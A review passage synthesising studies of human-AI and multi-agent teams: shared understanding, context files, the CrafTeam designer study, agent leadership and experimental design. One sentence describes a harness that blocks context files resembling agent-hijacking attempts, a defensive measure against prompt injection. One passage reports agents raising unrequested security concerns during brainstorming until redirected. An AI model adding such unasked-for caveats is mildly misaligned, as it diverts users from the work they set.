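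Demir, McNeese and Cooke reported in 2017 that teams with a synthetic pilot volunteered less information than all-human teams, and that teams that volunteered more tended to perform better. In a 2018 study by McNeese, Demir, Cooke and Myers, teams with the synthetic pilot performed about as well overall as teams with an inexperienced human pilot, but processed targets less efficiently. Teams with an experienced human pilot did best. Volunteering the right information requires some idea of what a teammate will need and when. The synthetic pilot was not a language model, so current agents may not share its weakness at this.

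Schelble and colleagues (2022) compared the mental models of human-only and mixed teams of three in a simulation of a city's emergency services. People felt that they shared less understanding with agents than with other people, and mental models were less consistently similar in mixed teams. Understanding developed over repeated rounds in both kinds of team, and communication sped it up. Mixed teams particularly benefited from messages about actions and from explicit goals. These agents were not built on language models either.

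People usually check that they understand each other as they talk. They ask which button the other person means, repeat a detail or say "got it". Linguists call these grounding acts, because they establish common ground, the knowledge that both people know they share. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh and colleagues gave language models conversations between people and compared the models' replies with what the people had said next. The models' replies were on average 77.5% less likely to contain grounding acts than the people's. The study tested models available in 2023 on existing conversations, so the figure doesn't show how often current agents check their understanding during real work.

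*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how people and GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, build common ground while working together live. In each pair, a "helper" saw a pattern of four pieces and explained it by text to a "worker", who chose from 24 pieces, many of them similar. Each of the 40 participants was paired with the model, half as helpers and half as workers. In half of the pairs, the helper also saw snapshots of the worker's progress. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same pieces in different arrangements.

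Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the helper could see the worker's progress. In earlier experiments, human pairs without a shared view talked more to make up for it, but the human-AI pairs used about as many words either way. When the human was the helper, the pairs made fewer clarifications and corrections without a shared view than with one. When one person asked whether a piece was right, GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece.

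The pairs also failed to improve over the four puzzles. In one pair, the human had to tell GPT-4.1 to rotate the same piece in two successive puzzles. People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. Some began to use the identification numbers that GPT-4.1 had introduced for the pieces, while the model kept giving long descriptions of pieces that a person would have given a short name such as "the spiral".

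The experiment had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and no human pairs did the same puzzles. Chen and colleagues' human pairs, who offer a rough comparison, reproduced the route about equally well whether or not the guide could see the drawing (65% and 67% accuracy). This fits the idea that people can make up for a missing view by talking, but the pairs' task was different and had no time limit.

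For now, a designer would do better to look at the same layout as the agent than to rely on the agent to ask when something is unclear.

### Giving everyone the same text

People usually try to give language-model agents a shared model by writing it down. They may put the team's goals and rules in each agent's prompt, as CrafTeam's users did with written guidelines, or write a specification of what the agents should produce. They may also keep notes, decisions and finished work in a repository that every member can consult.

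Programmers often use context files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes as a long-term memory for the agent. The files contain information such as how the program fits together, how to test it and which conventions to follow, so developers don't have to explain it again in every session. More than 60,000 public software projects have such a file.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether context files help coding agents. They gave four agents, using 2025 models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written a context file. They also gave the agents 300 tasks from projects without a context file, where the agents generated their own.

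Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Files generated by agents lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other. Neither drop was statistically significant, but these files raised costs by 20% and 23%.

The agents did follow the instructions. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files. But the overviews in many context files didn't help them find the relevant parts of the program sooner.

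The study measured only whether the finished program passed its tests. A context file could keep every button label in the railway's house style without improving that score. Another AI agent had also written detailed descriptions of the 138 tasks, which left less for a context file to add. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

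Other results are mixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists this study among the null or conflicting results, along with *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a smaller test with two agents and 12 tasks. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), other evaluations found that such files improved success, reduced running time or made no measurable difference to correctness.

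Two agents working on the same project may not receive the same text. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding-agent systems, reports that some of them look for context files under several names and use only the first one they find. Others load a folder's instructions only when the agent opens a file in that folder. One system, Hermes, blocks an entire context file if any of it resembles an attempt to hijack the agent.

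Agents may also ignore documents they have to find for themselves. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which agents worked on projects with rules about AI contributions. Without a reminder, the agents opened the file containing those rules in only 12 of 347 runs (about 3%).

Teams can enforce some rules without relying on an agent to read or interpret them. ContextCov turned the rules in context files into automatic checks, which raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. In the ticket-machine team, a program could reject any layout with text below a minimum size. This would make the agent's work more compatible with what the designer wants, even if the agent did not understand why the size mattered. But if the rule itself was wrong, such a check would not have caught the four crowded screens.

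### When the text goes out of date

Lindley and colleagues studied this problem in three teams. The first was a small scientific team that kept its notes, data definitions and specifications in a common repository. Before writing an analysis, an agent asked the team questions one at a time, and members often discussed the answers. Three people gave three different answers to one question, revealing a disagreement that might otherwise have stayed hidden. But much of the discussion that settled such disagreements never reached the repository or the agent. Colleagues who took over the work could see what the agent had produced but often not why.

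The second was a machine-learning research team that coordinated mainly through regular meetings. Seven of its members took part. Between meetings, members sometimes interpreted the same goal differently without realizing it. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow, and nothing checked that output against what the team had intended.

The third team was the researchers themselves. Their repository, the Assembly, contained goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts. The agents consulted the goals and specifications first, but these often weren't updated when the team's thinking changed in meetings. So members could act on an old goal even when everyone had access to the right information in the transcripts.

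Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle of four stages: build, act, drift and rebuild. The ticket-machine team builds an understanding when it writes down the four-screen limit, and acts on it when the agents produce layouts. The understanding drifts when the designer and the programmer change their minds over lunch, though drift isn't always harmful. To rebuild it, they would have to change the limit, explain why and make sure the agents use the new version.

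The three cases show how understanding can break down, but not how often it does or how much harm it does. They were small, and one was the researchers' own workplace. The researchers also used AI to help analyse the interviews and discussions. They drew partly on these cases to develop the framework, so they can't also use them to test it. Nobody has yet compared teams that follow the cycle with teams that don't.

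Rebuilding takes time, so Lindley and colleagues suggest doing it at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on possibly outdated information and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. For example, before the drafting agent hands its layouts to the programmer, it could ask the designer whether the four-screen limit still applies. Asking before every rough sketch would use up the attention the designer needs for judging the layouts.

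Recording the reason for a decision would also help. If a research agent knew from its instructions that the limit was meant to stop passengers from giving up, it could point out the conflict when it found complaints about small text. An agent given only the number four has no reason to connect the complaints to the limit.

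## What do people choose when they can set all five dimensions themselves?

Researchers usually form the teams they study, but Lim and colleagues asked 12 professional designers to form their own in CrafTeam, try them out and then form them again. CrafTeam is a technology probe, a working system given to people to see how they use it. The study can therefore show which teams designers prefer and why, but not which teams perform best.

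The 12 designers, six women and six men aged 26 to 35, worked at IT companies in South Korea and had already used AI agents in their jobs. Each sketched an ideal team on paper, then completed three cycles of forming a team, developing ideas with it for 15 minutes and reviewing the logs. They had 15 minutes to form the first team and five minutes to revise it before each later cycle. This produced 36 teams, each with one human. The topics came from the designers' own work and included a wearable AI device and a robot for children's emotional development. A 45-minute interview followed the third cycle.

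### The five settings

A team could have three to six members, made up of the designer and two to five agents. Lim and colleagues set the upper limit partly to avoid overloading the designer. To set the structure, the designer drew links between members and made each link either peer or hierarchical. Two members with no link between them could not message each other.

Each member then received one or more of four roles, and could do only what those roles allowed:

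- Idea Generation: write a new idea card or revise an existing one.
- Idea Evaluation: rate an idea from 1 to 7 for novelty, completeness and quality.
- Feedback: open a one-to-one chat with a linked member about an idea or the teamwork.
- Request: ask a linked member to generate an idea, evaluate one or give feedback.

For composition, the designer filled in a résumé-like persona with fields such as occupation, skills, personality, age and dislikes. The shared mental model was a text describing the task (procedures, likely outcomes and how to handle them) and the team (members' habits and beliefs). CrafTeam included both texts in the agents' prompts.

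The agents ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each one chose an action its roles allowed, carried it out, then waited 30 to 60 seconds before choosing again, unless a message from another member ended the wait early.

### What changed over three cycles

In a single-tier hierarchy, one or a few leaders directly manage everyone else. A multi-tier hierarchy has managers in between.

| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
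|---|---|---|---|
| Mean team size, including the designer | 5.00 | 4.08 | 4.75 |
| Flat teams | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Single-tier hierarchies | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Multi-tier hierarchies | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Roles per agent, out of four | 3.27 | 2.68 | 2.82 |
| Mean length of the guidelines, in syllables | 227 | 195 | 190 |
| Ideas produced by all teams | 151 | 146 | 154 |
| Designers' mean rating of ideas | 3.12 | 4.06 | 4.51 |
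| Agents' mean rating of ideas | 5.36 | 5.37 | 5.37 |

The designers made their teams smaller after the first cycle, then enlarged them again, though not quite to the original size. The number of ideas hardly changed, even though the number of agents with the Idea Generation role fell from 43 to 29 before rising to 37. Each agent with that role produced an average of 5.07 ideas in the second cycle, up from 3.49 in the first, which looks like a benefit of giving agents fewer roles.

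In the logs, each agent started about eight actions in every cycle, counting ideas, evaluations, feedback chats and requests. (The article's text reports slightly fewer feedback chats than its table, but the total is about eight either way.) An agent with fewer roles spent more of these actions on ideas, which seems to explain its higher idea count. The higher count doesn't show that the agent had become better at generating ideas.

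The designers' ratings rose by 1.39 points on a seven-point scale, the study's most encouraging result, but they might have risen somewhat even if the designers had kept the same team throughout. The designers knew they had just revised the team, and by the third cycle they had practised telling agents what they wanted for two rounds. They also rated at most about a quarter of the ideas, giving 118 ratings for 451 ideas.

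The agents' ratings stayed at about 5.4 and varied little from idea to idea, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 compared with 1.4 to 1.7 for the designers. Because the agents gave nearly every idea a 5 or a 6, their ratings aren't much help in choosing between ideas.

Other models have shown similar rating patterns. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judging stories gave every AI-written story the same score on some dimensions. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) found that GPT-4o and two other automatic scorers rated machine-made ideas higher than human ones, but that the difference reversed after controlling for how elaborate the ideas were. CrafTeam's agents mostly rated one another's ideas, which were much longer than the designers'.

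Better instructions might help a little. Furukawa (2025), in *Manipulating Evaluation Bias in Reasoning LLMs for Idea Evaluation*, found that GPT-5's scores moved up or down systematically when it was prompted to be lenient or strict. But if a stricter prompt lowers every idea's score by two points, the ranking stays the same, so the scores are no more useful for choosing which idea to develop. The choice of model also matters. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) reports that models apply different standards and that their ratings correlate moderately with people's.

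### What the designers concluded

All 12 designers left idea generation to the agents and wrote only seven of the 451 ideas themselves. They said that brainstorming and writing descriptions are tiring for people but instant for AI. One added that people, unlike agents, hold back ideas because they fear their colleagues' judgment. Four designers doubted that this division of work produced good ideas, saying that many of the agents' suggestions were not novel or practical enough to use.

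The designers also concluded that they had to lead the team themselves. Most had hoped for a team that would run with little help, and many appointed agents as leaders or middle managers. One designer complained that an agent leader kept the conversation going without deciding anything, leaving the team "going in circles". Another had expected the leader to pass a request on to whichever members suited it, but it didn't. The agents' comments were generally valid, but no agent preferred one idea strongly enough to drop the others, so the team kept returning to similar concepts, which Lim and colleagues call an unproductive loop.

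Leading the team broke the loop but gave designers a lot of work. One designer with only three agents found that each request for feedback meant checking that agent's earlier work, and that the agents worked faster than anyone could read. This is the queue that limits fan-out. Designers responded by using fewer agents or finding simpler ways to manage them. They disagreed about how closely to watch the agents. One noticed that agents were raising security concerns at an early stage and told them to concentrate on novelty. Another found the agents' conversations too noisy to read and wanted only their conclusions.

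The third lesson was to specialise the agents. Designers began with generalists, partly because they believed that good teams respect everyone's contribution. But they found that an agent with every role did each one superficially, and they struggled to keep track of who had done what. One designer pointed out that it would seem unfair to tell a human colleague to evaluate ideas but never suggest any, but that nobody minds giving an agent such a narrow role.

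Their teams were less specialised than the ones they recommended, and in the last cycle the average agent still had 2.82 of the four roles. Evidence from agents-only teams also gives only limited support for specialised roles. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of pairs of GPT-4 agents (a 2023 model). In some pairs, one agent generated ideas and the other evaluated them, while in others both agents did both. The clearest benefit of separate roles was more useful ideas on one of the three tasks, which asked how society could save water. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises developers on when to use fewer specialised subagents and move their work back into the main agent.

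Finally, the designers varied the agents' personas, because agents with similar personas produced overlapping ideas. One designer said the first team felt like running three copies of GPT in parallel. This person noticed that an agent with a designer's persona leaned towards design and one with a developer's persona towards technology, and then added a civil servant to get ideas about national policy. Three other designers used personas to make some evaluators offer only praise and others only criticism.

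Hu and colleagues tested personas in their agents-only teams and found no gain in creativity. GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.267 when members had different personas and 0.269 when they had none. Different personas made ideas more useful (0.585 compared with 0.534) but less novel (0.480 compared with 0.541), the opposite of what CrafTeam's designers wanted. The two results may not conflict, because Hu and colleagues based their personas on real participants and emphasised styles of creative thinking, whereas the designers relied on occupations. Hu and colleagues also scored ideas one at a time, so they could have missed a benefit if a persona such as a civil servant widened the range of a team's ideas without improving the average one.

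### Replace an agent or develop it?

Several designers treated agents as colleagues who might grow. One suggested pairing a senior with a junior, and another split the team into two competing groups, hoping both would improve. They came to see such strategies as less effective for agents. Lim and colleagues attribute this to agents' lack of emotional motivation and social learning. Replacing a weak agent was more practical. One designer said that helping a person develop is worthwhile because dismissing them is hard, whereas anyone can swap in a better model.

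The agents had little chance to prove otherwise. CrafTeam gave them a long-term memory for design knowledge, successful strategies and how reliable each teammate seemed, but eight actions in 15 minutes provide few lessons to store.

One designer wanted to simulate 100 teams, award points for strong ideas and keep the winner. CrafTeam produced 12 or 13 ideas per team, so someone would have to score about 1,250 ideas. If agents did the scoring and gave nearly every idea 5.4, the winner would be close to random.

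Agents are also easier to replace if the team's knowledge is stored outside any one agent. Churchill (2026), in *Orchestration Is the Easy Part of an Agent Fleet*, describes how the company Workloft uses a shared memory that remains when an agent is replaced, so the next one can start where the last one stopped. Churchill found that coordinating the agents was easy compared with keeping that memory accurate, because a stored decision stays in it after people have changed their minds.

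### How strong is the case for human leadership?

Lim and colleagues conclude that people should orchestrate such teams by setting the direction and priorities and combining what the agents produce. They think this is needed partly because creative work has no predefined right answer and moves forward only when someone makes a subjective choice. *Toward User-Orchestrated Human–Multi-Agent Teams for Co-Creation* repeats the argument, based on the same study. Hong, one of the researchers, says more generally in the talk *Beyond the Average* that fully autonomous agents often get stuck in unproductive loops because they can't make subjective value judgements.

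The study provides little evidence for such a general claim. Half the designers had a single-tier hierarchy from the start, and the number rose from six to eight, a net increase of only two. Agents were in overall charge of only three single-tier teams and apparently one multi-tier team. One designer created all three of those single-tier teams, keeping an agent in charge in every cycle. Most of the disappointment with agent leaders must therefore have been with agents serving as middle managers under a human.

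The study also had only one condition. No designer tackled the same topic with the same agents under both a human leader and an agent leader, and nobody outside the team judged the ideas. People may simply prefer ideas they steered themselves. The designers steered more over time, starting 18 feedback chats in the first cycle and 38 in the third, but that doesn't show that steering improved the ideas.

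Short sessions were especially hard for agent leaders. A leader that takes about eight actions in total and can talk to only one member at a time will struggle to direct four others, even with a clear vision. The designers also had trouble addressing the whole team, because CrafTeam had no group chat. Some used the written guidelines to send everyone instructions, such as to focus on services for connected devices, and were frustrated that they couldn't change the text during a session.

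Every team had only one human, so the question of whose preferences should win didn't arise. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of users who each had their own agent, using recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The groups did worse than when one agent served everyone, and in some settings they stalled as they grew. Naming a leader and stating clear priorities improved results when the agents shared a budget. Leadership may well matter, but the experiment had no real humans and doesn't show that the leader has to be human.

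### Creative work, the interface or the model?

The GPT-4 pairs that Luan and colleagues studied didn't get stuck on other creative tasks, which suggests that creative work itself doesn't make agents indecisive. One agent wrote an idea of 50 to 100 words, and the other scored it out of 10 and suggested improvements. They repeated this until the second agent gave a 10, which took just under four rounds on average. Human judges rated the results as more creative than those of 102 human pairs on all three tasks.

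This shows that a loop between agents can be productive on an open-ended task, even with an older model than CrafTeam's. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 had good taste. The stopping rule ended each pair's work once the evaluator was satisfied, and the human pairs were volunteers from a university's pool, not professional designers. Each pair of agents also worked on a single idea, whereas CrafTeam's agents faced a growing number of ideas with no rule for when to stop.

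Hu and colleagues found that both human teams and agent teams had more creative ideas when their conversations ranged widely. In one highly rated discussion of plastic waste, GPT-4.1 agents moved from economic incentives to blockchain, then to biotechnology and living organisms. A poorly rated discussion stayed on refinements of its first concept.

The interface probably explains much of CrafTeam's loop. None of the four roles allowed an agent to choose or discard an idea, so a leader could express a preference only through a score or a comment. A hierarchical link gave the higher member no extra actions. Across all 36 teams, the agents made 34 requests, mostly to one another, of which 33 were for feedback or evaluation and one was for a new idea. The designers made 72 requests, 49 of them for ideas.

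Designers of other systems have built in decision-making, and an agent that has to decide will do so, though possibly badly. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, the leader of a hierarchical agents-only team gives each member its own instructions and makes the final decision, even against the majority. *Towards AI as Colleagues* (2025), which pairs a person with several persona agents to develop ideas, tells its system architect persona to assert authority when the product's structure is at risk.

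The model also matters, and GPT-4o was already old when the study appeared in 2026. Osmani (2026) reports in *Claude Code Swarms* that by that February, a lead agent in the programming tool Claude Code could hand work to several teammates and coordinate them while they worked in parallel. This is close to what the disappointed designer had expected of an agent leader. The team of 1,000 agents that Martin and colleagues described in November reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

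*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes an experience in daily work much like CrafTeam's. Groth, who develops Mac apps, had been running several agents at once, copying bug reports from one to another and trying to remember which was changing what. Over the summer, the coding app Codex gained the ability for one agent thread to start others and send them messages, and Groth put an agent in charge of each project. That agent creates a thread for each piece of work and coordinates the threads, but builds nothing itself. In two weeks the agents made more changes to one app than Groth had made in five years. This is one developer's experience, and a count of changes doesn't measure their quality, but Groth credits the new Codex feature, which again suggests that the interface matters.

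But programs and proofs are easier to check than design ideas, and models have improved much less at matters of taste. *TASTE* (2026) collected designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics and tested whether vision-language models would pick the same image as most of five designers. They did so 51–54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Among verdicts that stayed the same after the two images swapped places, agreement was 55–66%.

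Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research in *TASTE*, which is unrelated to the other test of that name. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, despite leading on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points.

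Experts are not that consistent either. The researchers agreed with one another only an estimated 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by having them talk through their disagreements and then keeping only confident preferences with a clear gap in scores. When experts disagree this much, a leader can be useful without being right, because a team that commits to a reasonable idea can at least develop it. An agent could break the loop just by making a decision, if the system required one. Picking the best idea is harder, and the designers had good reason not to rely on GPT-4o for that.

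Some of the remaining hesitation is deliberate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills routine gaps in its instructions and can ask a question while it continues other work, but waits for the user before consequential decisions. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, humans likewise set the strategy and Claude carries it out. An agent leader that follows this policy will still ask the designer to choose the direction.

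A coordinating agent could send people fewer questions than CrafTeam's agents did. Groth's orchestrator initially used coloured symbols in thread titles to show which threads were stuck, needed information or had work ready for approval, so he didn't have to open them all. He still describes himself as the bottleneck, even with an agent coordinating the others. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues) found that people can also inspect and correct a team's plan while the team is working. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how much control the person wants and how much damage a bad plan could do.

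## Can the effects of the five dimensions be told apart?

CrafTeam's designers changed their teams' size, roles and guidelines between cycles, so the rise in their ratings can't be attributed to any one change. A careful experiment can do better, but varying one dimension while holding the other four fixed is not enough. Changing one dimension often changes another, and its effect can depend on how the others are set. Shared mental models, for example, are partly a product of the other four. There are also far too many possible teams to test them all.

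### Changing one dimension moves another

Suppose the ticket-machine team of one designer and three agents takes on a fifth member.

| | Original team | With a fourth agent | With a second designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Possible links | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humans' share of the team | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Links in a hub | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of possible links that a hub uses | 50% | 40% | 40% |

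In a four-member hub team, one member is linked to each of the others, which uses 50% of the possible links. If a fifth member joins and the team stays a hub, that share falls to 40%, and the central member has one more colleague to deal with. Keeping the share at 50% would take a fifth link, and the team would no longer be a hub. An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of size therefore has to decide which feature of the structure to hold constant, and that choice can change the result.

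In a team with one human, team size determines the ratio of humans to agents. Every CrafTeam team had one human, so even complete data on all 36 teams couldn't separate the effect of a larger team from the effect of a smaller share of humans. Separating them requires teams that vary in the number of humans as well as the number of agents. For example, a team of one human and three agents has the same size as a team of two humans and two agents but a different ratio, while a team of one human and two agents has the same ratio as a team of two humans and four agents but a different size.

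The agents-only study *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* has a similar problem with structure. Its flat teams had three, five or seven agents, because an odd number avoids ties in a vote. Its hierarchies had four agents (a leader and three subordinates) or seven (a leader, two managers and four subordinates). The two structures can therefore be compared at the same size only in teams of seven. But the flat teams voted, while a leader decided for the hierarchies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of who talks to whom from the effect of who has the right to decide.

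### When one effect depends on another

An interaction effect occurs when the effect of one dimension depends on the setting of another. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) looked for one in teams of simulated humans and an agent. The teams worked on 38 archaeology tasks, each with data tables and a question, such as in which century house sizes and daggers declined together for the second time.

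Every team had one agent and up to two simulated humans. DeepSeek V3.2, a 2025 model, played all the members. The data specialist concentrated on columns, filters and calculations, and the researcher on what the question meant and whether the evidence supported the answer.

Some teams had only a plain shared workspace. Others also had a shared memory, approval steps or both. Before starting, members built the memory by discussing who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence the answer needed, then writing down what they agreed. In an approval step, a particular member had to approve an action before it took effect. Each of three sets of members worked under all four arrangements, which makes 12 variants, and the agent working alone was the 13th. Each variant did all 38 tasks three times, for a total of 1,482 sessions.

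The table shows average performance on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how far an average is likely to be off by chance. The agent alone scored 0.71 (0.05).

| Team | Plain workspace | Shared memory only | Approval steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and data specialist | 0.69 (0.06) | 0.73 (0.05) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.72 (0.05) |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 (0.07) | 0.64 (0.05) | 0.71 (0.05) | 0.73 (0.06) |
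| Agent and both specialists | 0.63 (0.06) | 0.69 (0.06) | 0.64 (0.06) | 0.76 (0.05) |

In the plain workspace, adding the researcher to the agent and data specialist changed performance by 0.63 − 0.69 = −0.06. With both aids, it changed performance by 0.76 − 0.72 = +0.04. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

0.04 − (−0.06) = 0.10

If this is real, nobody can say whether a third member helps without also saying how the team coordinates. But the evidence for it is weak. If the four averages were independent, the standard error of the interaction would be

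√(0.06² + 0.06² + 0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.11

That is larger than the interaction itself, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.12 to 0.32.

Every team did the same tasks, so the averages are not independent. A hard task lowers all four scores, and much of that drop cancels out in the subtraction, so the true standard error is probably smaller than the estimate that assumes independence. It would have to be less than half that estimate for the interaction to be statistically significant. That would require any two variants' scores to correlate at about 0.8 across the tasks, and the published averages don't show whether they were that closely correlated. Kotalwar and colleagues call for more tasks and more repetitions to support causal claims.

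Even a precise estimate would leave the cause unclear, because adding the third member changed both the team's size and its composition. The team went from two members to three, from one specialism to two, and from one simulated human per agent to two. The missing comparison is an agent with two data specialists. If that team also scored 0.63 in the plain workspace, size would be the likely cause of the drop. If it stayed at 0.69, the cause would seem to be combining the two specialisms.

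Replacing the data specialist with the researcher is a cleaner test of composition, since the team still has two members. The scores hardly changed (0.69 and 0.68 in the plain workspace, 0.72 and 0.73 with both aids). It therefore seems to have mattered little which specialist joined the agent, but this doesn't show what happens when both join.

The aids also change several things at once. The memory is meant to improve shared understanding, while the approval steps change who has the right to decide. In the three-person teams, the average number of messages also rose from about 6 to 18. The two aids seem to work better together in these teams, but the teams being compared also differed in who chose the approvers. The researchers chose them for teams with only approval steps, whereas teams with both aids chose their own.

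The teams also did less well on a separate measure, for which a model judged how well the evidence in each session supported the submitted answer. The agent alone scored 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the three-person team in the plain workspace and 0.23 with both aids. These differences are also small relative to their standard errors.

### Shared understanding is partly a result

Suppose linking the drafting agent directly to the review agent lets the ticket-machine team produce seven more usable layouts a week. Six of these come from the two agents learning to define finished work the same way, and one comes from faster messages.

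An analyst might compare teams with and without the link while statistically holding shared understanding constant. The analysis would find a gain of one layout, the link's direct effect, because it excludes the six layouts gained through shared understanding. A designer who adds the link gets the total effect of seven. Similarly, Mathieu and colleagues found that team process fully mediated the effect of similar mental models, which explains how the models had their effect and does not show that they were unimportant.

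Controlling for understanding can also make the link appear to have an effect it doesn't have. If teams without the link understand one another well, something else must explain it, perhaps more experienced designers. If experienced designers also produce better layouts, the link could look harmful when the analyst compares teams with equally good understanding, because the unlinked teams would tend to have the better designers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that the right controls depend on what causes what, which analysts cannot determine from the statistical form of the data alone.

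The difficulty remains even when researchers randomise the first step. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people in groups of three, some of which included one or two agents with a supportive or contrarian persona. Contrarian agents reduced the quality of discussion and psychological safety (how safe people feel speaking up). Supportive agents improved discussion without affecting safety.

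Yan and colleagues then tested whether the agents' emotional and social language explained these effects. It partly explained the effect on discussion, but the effect on safety was largely direct. The personas' total effects are well supported because Yan and colleagues assigned the personas at random. But they didn't assign the language separately, so another feature of a persona, such as how often the agent objected to ideas, could account for part of what they attribute to language.

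### Too many teams to try

Six members form 15 pairs. Each pair can be unlinked, linked as equals or ranked in either direction, which makes four settings per pair and

4¹⁵ = 1,073,741,824

possible patterns. Many of these amount to the same team. If one member is the designer and the other five are identical agents, swapping two agents changes nothing, but at least 8.9 million different patterns remain. Some are also absurd, such as three agents that each direct the next in a circle.

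Roles multiply the number of possible teams again. In CrafTeam, each member had at least one of four roles, which allows 15 sets of roles per member and 15⁶, or about 11.4 million, allocations for a team of six. Combined with the billion patterns of links, that makes about 12 quadrillion possible teams, not counting differences in personas.

The number of teams would matter much less if the effects of links added up. Each pair would then need three estimates, one comparing each kind of link with no link, so 45 estimates would be enough to predict the result of every pattern. Allowing each pair's effect to depend on the setting of one other pair adds 945 more. Interactions therefore cause most of the difficulty, and experiments that vary one dimension at a time can't detect them.

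### What existing studies can compare

Published experiments on mixed teams cover only a small share of the possible combinations of the five dimensions. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, classified 54 of these experiments, and 34 used a team of one human and one AI. Because such a pair has a fixed size and only one possible link, these 34 experiments can test roles, personas or shared understanding, but they cannot show the effect of size and can show very little about structure.

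The larger teams had either several humans with one AI or several AIs with one human. No team had several of both, so none of the studies can compare a team with one twice its size that has the same ratio of humans to AIs. Four papers compared teams of one human and two AIs with teams of two humans and one AI, which changes the ratio while keeping the size at three. McNeese and colleagues also used this design in their simulated emergency services.

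The effects of leadership and communication are almost impossible to separate in these studies. In Hughes and Habli's classification, all 27 teams that communicated up and down a hierarchy had one designated leader, and all 24 teams in which everyone could communicate freely had shared or rotating leadership. Only the three remaining teams, in which messages passed through a central member, varied in leadership. Part of this overlap comes from the classification itself, because in a team of two, hierarchical and free communication differ only in who has authority. Even so, pooling the studies would not show whether a team did well because of its leadership or its communication pattern.

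Two studies can also look at quite different teams of the same size. In one, an AI suggests what a picture shows and a person decides. In another, a person and an AI play as equals in the car-football game *Rocket League*. Hughes and Habli argue that a finding about sharing leadership in the second team would be hard to apply to the first, where one member is always in charge.

They included only papers published before April 2025 with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so they missed research that used other terms. *Developing a Team Classification Scheme for Human-Agent Teaming* (Chung, Holder and colleagues, 2024) had a different starting point and found much the same pattern. It reviewed 25 testbeds, the simulated environments used in 68 studies. A large share involved one human and one agent, the human usually led, and the way the team worked tended to stay the same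 over time.

Each testbed served almost three studies on average, so the 68 studies probably contain far fewer than 68 independent choices about how to set up a team. If a testbed allows only one pattern of communication, every study that uses it must use that pattern. The University of Michigan's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025) reports that a later analysis of testbeds found a need for more complex ones.

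### Crossing the dimensions

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen settings. With two settings for each of five dimensions, there are 2⁵ = 32 kinds of team. A researcher can estimate the average effect of size by comparing the 16 kinds of large team with the 16 kinds of small team. The other settings are equally common in both groups, so they can't explain the difference. The researcher can use the same data to estimate how the effect of size varies with structure.

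In a two-by-two design with equal groups, detecting an interaction takes four times as many teams as detecting an average effect of the same size. This is because the interaction, calculated as in the archaeology example, has twice the standard error.

A fractional design saves work by testing only some of the combinations. If the researcher writes each setting as −1 or +1 and always makes the fifth setting the product of the other four, 16 kinds of team remain. The five average effects can still be separated from all the interactions between two dimensions, but each of those interactions is mixed with the interaction between the other three dimensions.

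Cutting the design to eight kinds of team is riskier. For example, the researcher might code large teams, all-to-all networks and specialised roles as +1, and small teams, hubs and general roles as −1, then set the code for roles to the product of the codes for size and structure. Specialised roles would then appear only in large all-to-all teams and small hub teams. If those teams did better, the reason could be their roles, or that large teams need direct links while small ones work better as hubs. No analysis of only these eight kinds of team could separate the two explanations.

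Several researchers have varied more than one dimension at once in agents-only teams. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) tested every combination of five types of agent, eight networks and three levels of task complexity 20 times, for a total of 2,400 games. Every network had 16 agents with three neighbours each, and so 24 links. The design can therefore separate the effect of how the links are arranged from the effect of how many there are, but it can't show whether the best arrangement for 16 agents would also suit six.

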